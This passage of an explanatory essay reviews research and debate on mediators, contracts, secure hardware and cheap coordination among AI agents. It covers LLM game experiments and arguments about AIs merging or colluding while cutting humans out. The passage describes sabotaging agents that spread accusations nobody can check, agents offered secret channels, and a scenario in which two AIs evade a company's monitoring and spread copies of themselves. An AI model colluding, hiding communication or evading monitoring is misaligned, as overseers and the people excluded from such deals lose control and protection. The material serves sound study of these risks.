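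This arrangement protects the calculation but not the judgement, since all three computers will make the same mistakes if they run the same model. This problem is greatest for Leskelä's arbitrator, which is useful because it understands things about A and B that they can't work out for themselves. A and B could test it on agents whose behaviour they already know, such as their own earlier versions. But it could pass every such test and still have a hidden bias that favours B only in one very valuable deal.

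## How language models behave when offered a mediator or a secure environment

A mediator can't help an agent that refuses to delegate to it, and secure hardware adds little if an agent would share its secrets as freely without it. Researchers have recently tested how language models behave when offered a mediator or secure hardware.

### Mediators that models design and vote on

Tewolde and colleagues, whose theorem on mediators came up earlier, tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, and labelled the moves neutrally ("A0", "A1") so that models would be less likely to recite a known answer. The models played four games:

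- The *Prisoner's Dilemma* had the same payoffs as the disk-sharing game.
- In the *Public Goods Game*, each of three players keeps a point or contributes it. Contributions grow by half, and all three players share the result equally. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but any player gains 0.5 by keeping its own point.
- In the *Traveler's Dilemma*, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that number. Otherwise the player who named the lower number gets 2 more than that number, and the other gets 2 less than it. Each therefore wants to go just below the other, which drives both down to 2.
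- In the *Trust Game*, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

In the mediation condition, each model first proposed a mediator by stating which move the mediator would make for the models that delegated to it, depending on how many did. Each model could then vote for any number of the proposals. The proposal with the most votes won, and the software broke ties at random. Each model then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or make its own move.

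Other conditions let the same players meet repeatedly, showed players how new partners had behaved before (reputation), or let players sign contracts that attached payments to moves. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times in nearly all conditions, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

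| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation (better version) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

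Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts' average advantage over mediation came almost entirely from the Public Goods Game, the only game with three players. Full delegation is less likely in larger groups. If each player independently delegates 80% of the time, everyone delegates 64% of the time with two players but only 51% with three.

Most of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium. The rate was 80% to 89% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, and about 22% lower in the Traveler's Dilemma and the Public Goods Game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of the latter games, Qwen3-30B's often failed in the Traveler's Dilemma, and GPT-5.2's often failed in the Public Goods Game. One sample prompt in the paper shows a winning mediator that cooperates even when only one player delegates, which leaves that player open to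 exploitation.

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". Under mediation, GPT-4o's average score was 0.24 and Qwen3-30B's was 0.58, while the other four models scored between 0.76 and 0.87.

These failures explain the last column. The simulated selection starts with equal numbers of each model and, over 1,000 steps, increases the share of models that score well. The models don't learn, but those that delegate badly become rare. Mediation then reaches 1.00, but so do contracts, and repetition comes very close, so the result gives no reason to prefer mediators. The starting population also contained no agent built to exploit a mediator.

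The experiment shows that capable models can design a mediator and understand why they should use it, but it doesn't test whether they know when to trust one. The prompt stated the mediator's rule and the software carried it out exactly, so a model had nothing to gain from doubting it. When Tewolde and colleagues had another model classify the players' reasoning, trust came up often in repeated games but barely appeared under mediation. The games were also small, and players could not act outside them, for example by keeping a hidden reserve while delegating.

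### Mediators trained by trial and error

Before anyone tested mediators on language models, researchers studied them with reinforcement learning, in which programs learn a game from the payoffs they receive. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trained a mediator alongside the agents it served. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to delegate about 96% of the time to a mediator trained only to maximise its delegators' total payoff.

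The same mediator achieved almost nothing in a public goods game with ten agents. A version with three agents shows one reason. Suppose contributions double before the agents share them. If two agents delegate and the mediator contributes for both, the third gets 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining. Ivanov and colleagues solved this by training the mediator to account for the incentive to stay out. When only two agents delegate, the ideal mediator contributes just 75% of the time, which lowers the third agent's payoff to 1, so it gains nothing by staying out. Mediators trained this way achieved more than 80% of the possible gain in groups of 10 and 25.

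### A market with hostile traders

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* tests mediation in a more complicated setting. Eighteen copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 bartered three goods for 200 rounds, while the experimenters gradually added 16 simple programs that always cheated. Honest traders earned an average of 1,556 points with a mediator and 1,209 when they could only talk to each other.

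In the market, traders earned 1,130 with contracts, less than with no mechanism at all. Contracts had done best in the small games, where they only attached payments to moves. In the market, traders had to propose, review and sign each agreement, and faced a penalty for failing to deliver. They made 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. So a mechanism's ranking can depend heavily on how much work it takes to use.

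The experimenters then replaced the simple cheats with copies of DeepSeek-V3 instructed to sabotage the market. Under the most damaging version of the instructions, the saboteurs cited real trades and added accusations that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Honest traders earned 13% less than they had against the simple cheats. But they earned 14% more under an early, crude version, and the experimenters ran each version only once, so chance could account for much of either change. The saboteurs attacked the traders' confidence in each other and did not target the mediator, which was neutral and free by design.

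### Contracts that models write together

A contract that two models negotiate and software carries out is a very limited form of jointly built successor. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model crossed a board of coloured squares. Each step costs a chip of the square's colour. Each player starts with chips of mainly one colour, so it may need the other to pay for some steps. Without contracts, players broke about a third of their promises to pay. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

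Some boards required each player to get help from the other. Both players reached the goal on 61% of these boards without a contract and on 79% with a contract written in code. The figure was only 46% when the contract was in ordinary language and a judge model interpreted it at each turn.

The judge was accurate, and the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares. But players with a contract in ordinary language proposed fewer than half as many further deals, often because they thought the contract already gave them everything they needed, when on average it fell slightly short. Two AIs could make the same mistake with a successor that handles only part of their affairs, and stop cooperating on the rest.

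When only one player needed help, the contracts written in code raised that player's average reward by 68% but did not significantly change the other's. A stronger party that expected this would have little reason to sign. Wyse and colleagues mostly ran each model once per board and contract type, so the averages over many boards are more reliable than the results for any one model.

### Evidence about a secure environment

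Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, studied how models respond to evidence that they are in a secure environment. They used the earlier arrangement for selling an idea, in which secure hardware deletes everything if the inventor's and buyer's agents fail to agree. The inventor's agent should describe the idea freely inside such hardware and guard it elsewhere.

Ten models each played the inventor's agent for ten inventions under four conditions, with five runs per combination (2,000 in total). In the first condition, the model was told that the environment was not secure and that messages might leak. In the second, it was told that the environment was secure. In the other two, the model also had to use a tool to check the hardware's attestation before replying. The check passed in one and failed in the other. A judge model then scored each reply from 0 to 1 for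 how much of the invention's technical detail it revealed.

| Model | Not secure | Claimed secure | Attestation passed | Attestation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
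| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation than after a bare claim of security. A passed attestation made little difference on average compared with a bare claim, because seven models revealed more and three revealed less, which largely cancelled out.

The drops may not show distrust. Bottazzi and Park scored a single reply, so a model that reported the check's result and waited for the buyer to continue would get the same score as one that refused to share. At least half of GPT-4o's replies after a passed attestation revealed nothing. The instruction to check could also have made some models more cautious regardless of the result, and no condition tested this separately.

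It makes sense to react more strongly to a failure than to a pass, because a dishonest host might fake a pass but has no reason to fake a failure. Suppose half of all hosts are honest, honest hosts pass 99% of the time, and dishonest ones fake a pass 60% of the time. A pass raises the chance that a host is honest from 50% to 62%, while a failure lowers it to 2%.

The models' response to a host's unverified claim is harder to justify. The claim raised disclosure by almost half, even though a dishonest host can make it just as easily. The models revealed 0.45 on average when they had only the claim and 0.09 after a failed attestation check, so a host that would fail the check does better not to offer one. Where attestation is widely available, an agent should treat a missing attestation much like a failed one.

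The gains from delegation come from agents that share more, or hand over more, when they have good reason to. An agent that reacts only to warnings avoids some bad deals but misses good ones. If all agents behaved like the ten-model average, a host that paid for secure hardware would get barely more disclosure than one that merely claimed to have it, so few hosts would buy it. One remedy is to have an ordinary program check the attestation before the agent receives any secrets, so the model doesn't have to judge it. The agent would still need to share freely once the check had passed.

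Bottazzi and Park simulated the secure environment by having the tool return a result written in advance. They did this partly to save money and partly because nobody outside a real secure environment could read the replies to score them. This is probably a minor weakness, because a model sees only text in either case. But the experiment measures how models respond to a reported result and does not test whether they could spot a forged one.

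The study grew out of an earlier experiment in which Bottazzi and Park had language models play *Diplomacy*, a board game where players negotiate alliances. They expected the models to form more alliances if they had a secure place to negotiate. Instead, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly, though Bottazzi and Park give no figures for this comparison. They suspect that the models didn't recognise the protection they had, but didn't test this explanation directly.

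### A test of trust itself

In the experiments on mediators, trusting the mediator was always safe and free. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that comparisons of mechanisms largely ignore their costs. A better test would use a possibly corrupt mediator and charge players to inspect it.

One model could play the mediated Prisoner's Dilemma against a simple program that always delegates. Before each game, the software would give the other side control of the mediator with probability *e*, which the model would know. A captured mediator would exploit the model, as in the earlier example. Before choosing to delegate or defect, the model could check whether the mediator was honest, which would reduce its payoff by 0.2.

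As before, defecting yields 1 and delegating without an inspection yields an average of 2(1 − *e*). Inspecting, then delegating if the mediator is honest and defecting if it is captured, yields an average of 2(1 − *e*) + *e* − 0.2 = 1.8 − *e*.

| Chance that the mediator is captured | Defect | Delegate without inspecting | Inspect first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | Delegate |
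| 30% | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Inspect |
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Inspect |
| 70% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Inspect |
| 90% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Defect |

A model that weighs the risk correctly would delegate without inspecting when *e* is below 20%, inspect between 20% and 80%, and defect above 80%. If an inspection cost more than 0.5, it would never be worth buying. The experimenters could then change one feature at a time:

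- **Higher stakes.** If a captured mediator left the model with −8 instead of 0, the model should start inspecting once *e* passed about 2%.
- **Empty assurances.** The partner could say that the mediator is honest. This shouldn't affect the model's choice, since a dishonest partner would say the same.
- **Unreliable inspection.** If inspections missed a quarter of captured mediators, they would be worth buying only when *e* was between about 27% and 64%.
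- **A patient cheat.** Over many rounds, a captured mediator could behave honestly until an unusually valuable deal came up. The test would show whether the model inspects again before that deal.
- **Moves outside the game.** The partner could delegate and then secretly take points from the model.

Three runs per combination would be too few. Reliably distinguishing a model that chooses correctly 80% of the time from one that does so 90% of the time takes about 200 games per condition. Models might also buy too few inspections. In the market experiment, the two mechanisms that charged traders for using them, one for punishing cheats and one for filing complaints, came last, although punishment may also have ranked low because it destroys value directly.

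A similar experiment could test a jointly built successor. Two models would write a short program to manage their shared resources, and in half the trials the experimenters would secretly reward one of them for planting a flaw that favours it. The other model could pay to review the code. If reviewers missed a quarter of the planted flaws and never raised a false alarm, 20% of the programs that passed would be rigged. In the earlier 100-round example, a successor was better than ordinary trade only if that figure was below 12%.

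## Weighing delegation against its costs and its effects on outsiders

Dai treated the choice between trading and merging as a comparison of overhead costs, and the same comparison applies to every kind of third party. A and B should delegate only if they gain more from a binding deal than the third party costs them. They should measure that gain against what they would get without the deal, which may be better than mutual defection.

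### When the surplus doesn't cover the cost

Suppose A and B will play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times and are considering a mediator. It would cost 60 to build and 0.5 a round to run, and each party would spend 20 on inspecting it. Together they get 4 a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, so the mediator could gain them up to 200. If they would achieve 60% of that gain without it, because each wants the other to keep cooperating, the mediator adds only 80. (Language models achieved about 59% in the repeated games described earlier.)

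| | Compared with mutual defection | Compared with repeated dealing |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over 100 rounds | 200 | 80 |
| Building | −60 | −60 |
| Inspection by both parties | −40 | −40 |
| Running | −50 | −50 |
| Net result | 50 | −70 |

The mediator looks worthwhile compared with mutual defection, but A and B would do better without it. They would need to play about 333 rounds for it to break even.

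If ten such pairs shared one mediator and split the building cost, each pair's cost would still be 96, more than its gain of 80. Sharing the inspections too would lower that cost to 60, but most of the agents would then be relying on someone else's inspection.

The gain can also be much larger than in this example. Leskelä points out that agents without enforceable commitments keep losing resources to arms races and other preparations for conflict. Ending an arms race could justify building a very expensive successor, while a single purchase rarely justifies more than an escrow account.

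### Repeated dealing

Repetition supports cooperation because an agent that cheats now loses the other's cooperation later. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so players could expect four more rounds. If B defects and A never cooperates again, B gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, about 4 in total. B therefore does better by cooperating, without anyone having to build or inspect anything.

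This stops working when one deal is much bigger than the rest. If its payoffs are ten times the usual size, B gains 10 by defecting but still loses only about 4 later. Leskelä expects this problem to grow in a competition for expansion. As the stakes rise, agents expect fewer future dealings, because the winner of a large enough conflict could wipe out the others.

An agent with long-term plans would behave honestly while the stakes were low, whatever it meant to do later, so a good record in small deals is weak evidence about a large one. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is honest, a 25% chance that B cheats at every opportunity, and a 25% chance that B is waiting for a deal big enough to be worth cheating on. If B is honest in one small deal, A can rule out the constant cheat, which raises the chance that B is honest to 67% and the chance that B is waiting to 33%. A hundred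 more honest small deals would leave both figures unchanged, because an honest agent and a patient cheat would behave the same way in all of them.

A and B could rely on repetition for routine trades and pay for a mediator only when a deal is unusually large. They could also split the large deal into small steps, if it can be divided.

### Reputation and vouching

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice could look at how a new partner has treated others. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested made poor use of such records. They achieved 32% of the possible gain when they saw only a partner's own past moves, but 23% when they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. In theory the extra information should help, because it lets a player distinguish an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment. The models also cooperated less with partners that had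 cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

Agents could also vouch for each other, as in Leskelä's earlier example, where A can't read C but trusts B, which knows C from past dealings.

B would probably want payment for this. Leskelä mentions the *Myerson value*, a formula that gives a larger share of a group's gains to members who connect the others. Suppose a deal between A and C is worth 12 and they can reach it only through B. The deal fails if any of the three drops out, so the formula gives each 4. But if B earns 4 by vouching and nothing by refusing, it has a reason to vouch for C even when it has doubts. A could ask B for a deposit of 20, which B would lose if C cheated. B would then expect to gain by vouching only if it thought C was less than 20% likely to cheat.

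B's evidence is also about how C treats B. C may have treated B well because it valued their relationship, and it may have no such reason to treat A well. Leskelä calls the step from this sketch to a realistic scenario shaky, though she thinks human researchers could deliberately create more links of this kind while developing AI systems.

### Will AIs coordinate cheaply?

How often delegation is worthwhile depends on the resources needed to make binding deals. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai expects AIs to need far fewer resources than humans to coordinate, and to do so on a larger scale, for example by merging. Dai also gives a more general argument that doesn't depend on merging. AI designers, or an evolutionary process among AIs, can explore far more kinds of mind than biological evolution did. Some of these minds will be much better than humans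 at coordinating, and selection will favour them because coordination is a competitive advantage.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, agrees that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans, but he expects this ability to grow gradually, so that power would concentrate slowly enough for people to notice the harms and pull back. He also expects people to hand over control when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, so they would never have to deal with a perfectly unified coalition of AIs and could leave that problem to their smarter successors. One critic asked how he knew that the problem would still be solvable by then.

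Another objection to Dai is that selection may favour free riders. Organisms that cooperated could avoid fighting over resources, but genes spread if they let an organism benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai replies that the argument concerns cooperation with a mechanism that makes it mutual. The disagreement is then about whether such mechanisms will be reliable and need few resources. The simulated selection described earlier fits both views, because it favoured cooperation only when the models had a mechanism, and software enforced the mediators' rules and the contracts without using any resources.

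AIs may also be harder than humans to hold to a deal. Richard Ngo notes that people's bodies make it hard for them to hide from punishment, whereas a program that can copy itself anywhere might break agreements more easily.

Power could also concentrate without any deals between rivals. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai considers AGI, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work humans can. Human companies tend to stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. A company staffed by copies of one AI, all loyal to its chief executive, would avoid most of these costs and could grow much larger. A country might even place its whole economy under one AI. One sceptic doubts that copies would cooperate automatically, and expects that most of a billions-strong workforce of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, spread around the world,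 would side with the people they worked for. This objection is weaker against Dai's example, where all the copies serve the same person.

The best evidence would be the full cost of a binding deal between AIs from different developers, including inspections and failures. If Barnett is right, this cost will fall gradually, whereas a sudden drop would leave people little time to react. If Dai's selection argument is right, agents that can bind themselves will win business from equally capable agents that can't. Researchers could test this by charging agents to use a binding mechanism and including some agents built to free ride. The growth of companies run by a single AI would be weak evidence about merging, because copying could also explain it. Dai and Barnett could both be right if coordination becomes cheap slowly. The most important question would then be whether it becomes cheap before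 people hand over control.

### People outside the deal

Tewolde and colleagues warn that research on cooperation could help agents collude at the expense of everyone else. In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, two suspects cooperate by staying silent, and the police would not want a mediator to help them do so. Suppose two AI sellers cooperate by keeping their prices high, which earns them a combined 2 per round and costs their customers 3. A mediator that works perfectly would then do more harm than good, but the sellers' own cost test would include their gain and omit their customers' loss.

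Researchers don't agree on what counts as collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses an earlier definition, under which agents collude if they act for their joint benefit at a victim's expense. It argues for focusing instead on harm as judged by the platform's operator, whether or not the agents think they are better off. Its example of a harmed third party is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also says that agents must communicate, explicitly or implicitly, to collude. By that standard, they wouldn't need a mediator or a merger.

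*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) focuses on an agent's decision to accept an advantage that it knows is secret and unfair to others. Its experiments offer models a secret communication channel or a strategic hint, with the unfairness stated openly. Researchers could test mediators similarly, by offering agents a mediator whose published rule produces gains at a bystander's expense.

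Humans could be the outsiders in much larger deals. The economist Robin Hanson compares people in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. He argues that people would mainly need the robots to respect their property, and would be fairly safe if the robots applied the same laws to humans as to each other. Dai objects that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

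Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compares AIs to the European powers, which fought each other constantly yet divided up much of Africa and Asia more or less peacefully. A Native American who expected to benefit from the laws that kept the peace between Europeans would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo expects AIs to find deals that cut humans out in much the same way, even if their goals and owners differ and people have told them to compete.

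Barnett replies that law and trade emerge fairly reliably among agents of unequal power, because even the strong usually do better under them than by going to war. A group that coordinates unusually well need not destroy the legal system. Outsiders can also lose even when the strong don't coordinate, as when Spanish conquistadors defeated whole empires while fighting among themselves. Preventing AIs from making deals with each other would therefore not be enough to protect humans.

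People build the AIs and own the machines they run on, which gives them an advantage that colonised peoples lacked. This helps less if people can't see the deals the AIs make. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, an American AI and a Chinese one get around a company's monitoring and form something like a corporate merger. They spread hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs through the company's work, so that neither can easily betray the other.

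### Human control as an obstacle to merging

An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people shut it down or change how it works. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that isn't corrigible or is corrigible in a different way. If A's developer could rewrite the successor, B would have to trust that developer as well as the successor. If A's developer could not rewrite it, the developer would lose control of everything A had handed over. Developers that insist on control might then lose out to those that give it up.

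One possible reply is to make the developers parties to the deal, so that nobody can change the successor unless they all consent. Suppose there are two developers. Each has a 10% chance of wanting a change that serves only itself, and a 90% chance of recognising a real fault. If their judgements are independent, the choice looks like this:

| | Either developer can change the successor | Both must agree |
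|---|---|---|
| Chance of a self-serving change | 19% | 1% |
| Chance of fixing a real fault | 99% | 81% |

Requiring both developers to consent to changes to the successor nearly eliminates self-serving changes, but it leaves almost one fault in five unfixed. The developers could keep this requirement and let either of them pause the successor. However, a developer could then use the pause to extract better terms.

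This reply works best when both AIs answer to people. If B answered to nobody, it would hold the second veto itself, and A's developer could repair the successor only with B's permission. A developer should count that loss of control as a disadvantage of the merger.

Developers can also make narrower deals that leave their AI fully correctable. They could put resources in a simple escrow device that neither they nor the AI can override. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that a developer pay its own AI for helping to make later systems safe, by donating to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal, so the AI would have to trust those people.

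### Threats

Devices that make promises credible can also make threats credible. Suppose an extortionist demands 30 from B and threatens to destroy 50 of B's resources if B refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost the extortionist 10, so B can refuse if it expects the extortionist to avoid that cost. But if B knows that a program will carry out the threat automatically, B does better to pay.

The target of a threat can often refuse to help verify it, though, so Leskelä expects most commitments to favour cooperation. She notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages.

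If B examines such a program with probability *r*, and pays only if it does, the extortionist's expected payoff is 30*r* − 10(1 − *r*), which is positive only if *r* is above 25%. Targets can therefore make extortion unprofitable by ignoring most threats, though they suffer the damage if an extortionist goes ahead anyway.

Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices. Anyone can see at a glance how a bomb wired to a timer works, so its target can hardly avoid learning about it.

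People who run mediators could refuse to enforce threats, but would need a way to recognise them. They might reject any rule whose punishment leaves someone worse off than in the base game. The extortionist's program fails this test, but the mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes because a player who refuses to delegate still gets 1, the same as under mutual defection. Extending the test to people outside the deal would rule out the mediator that keeps prices high, but it would also block some useful deals, such as a merger that makes two companies more efficient and takes customers from a third.
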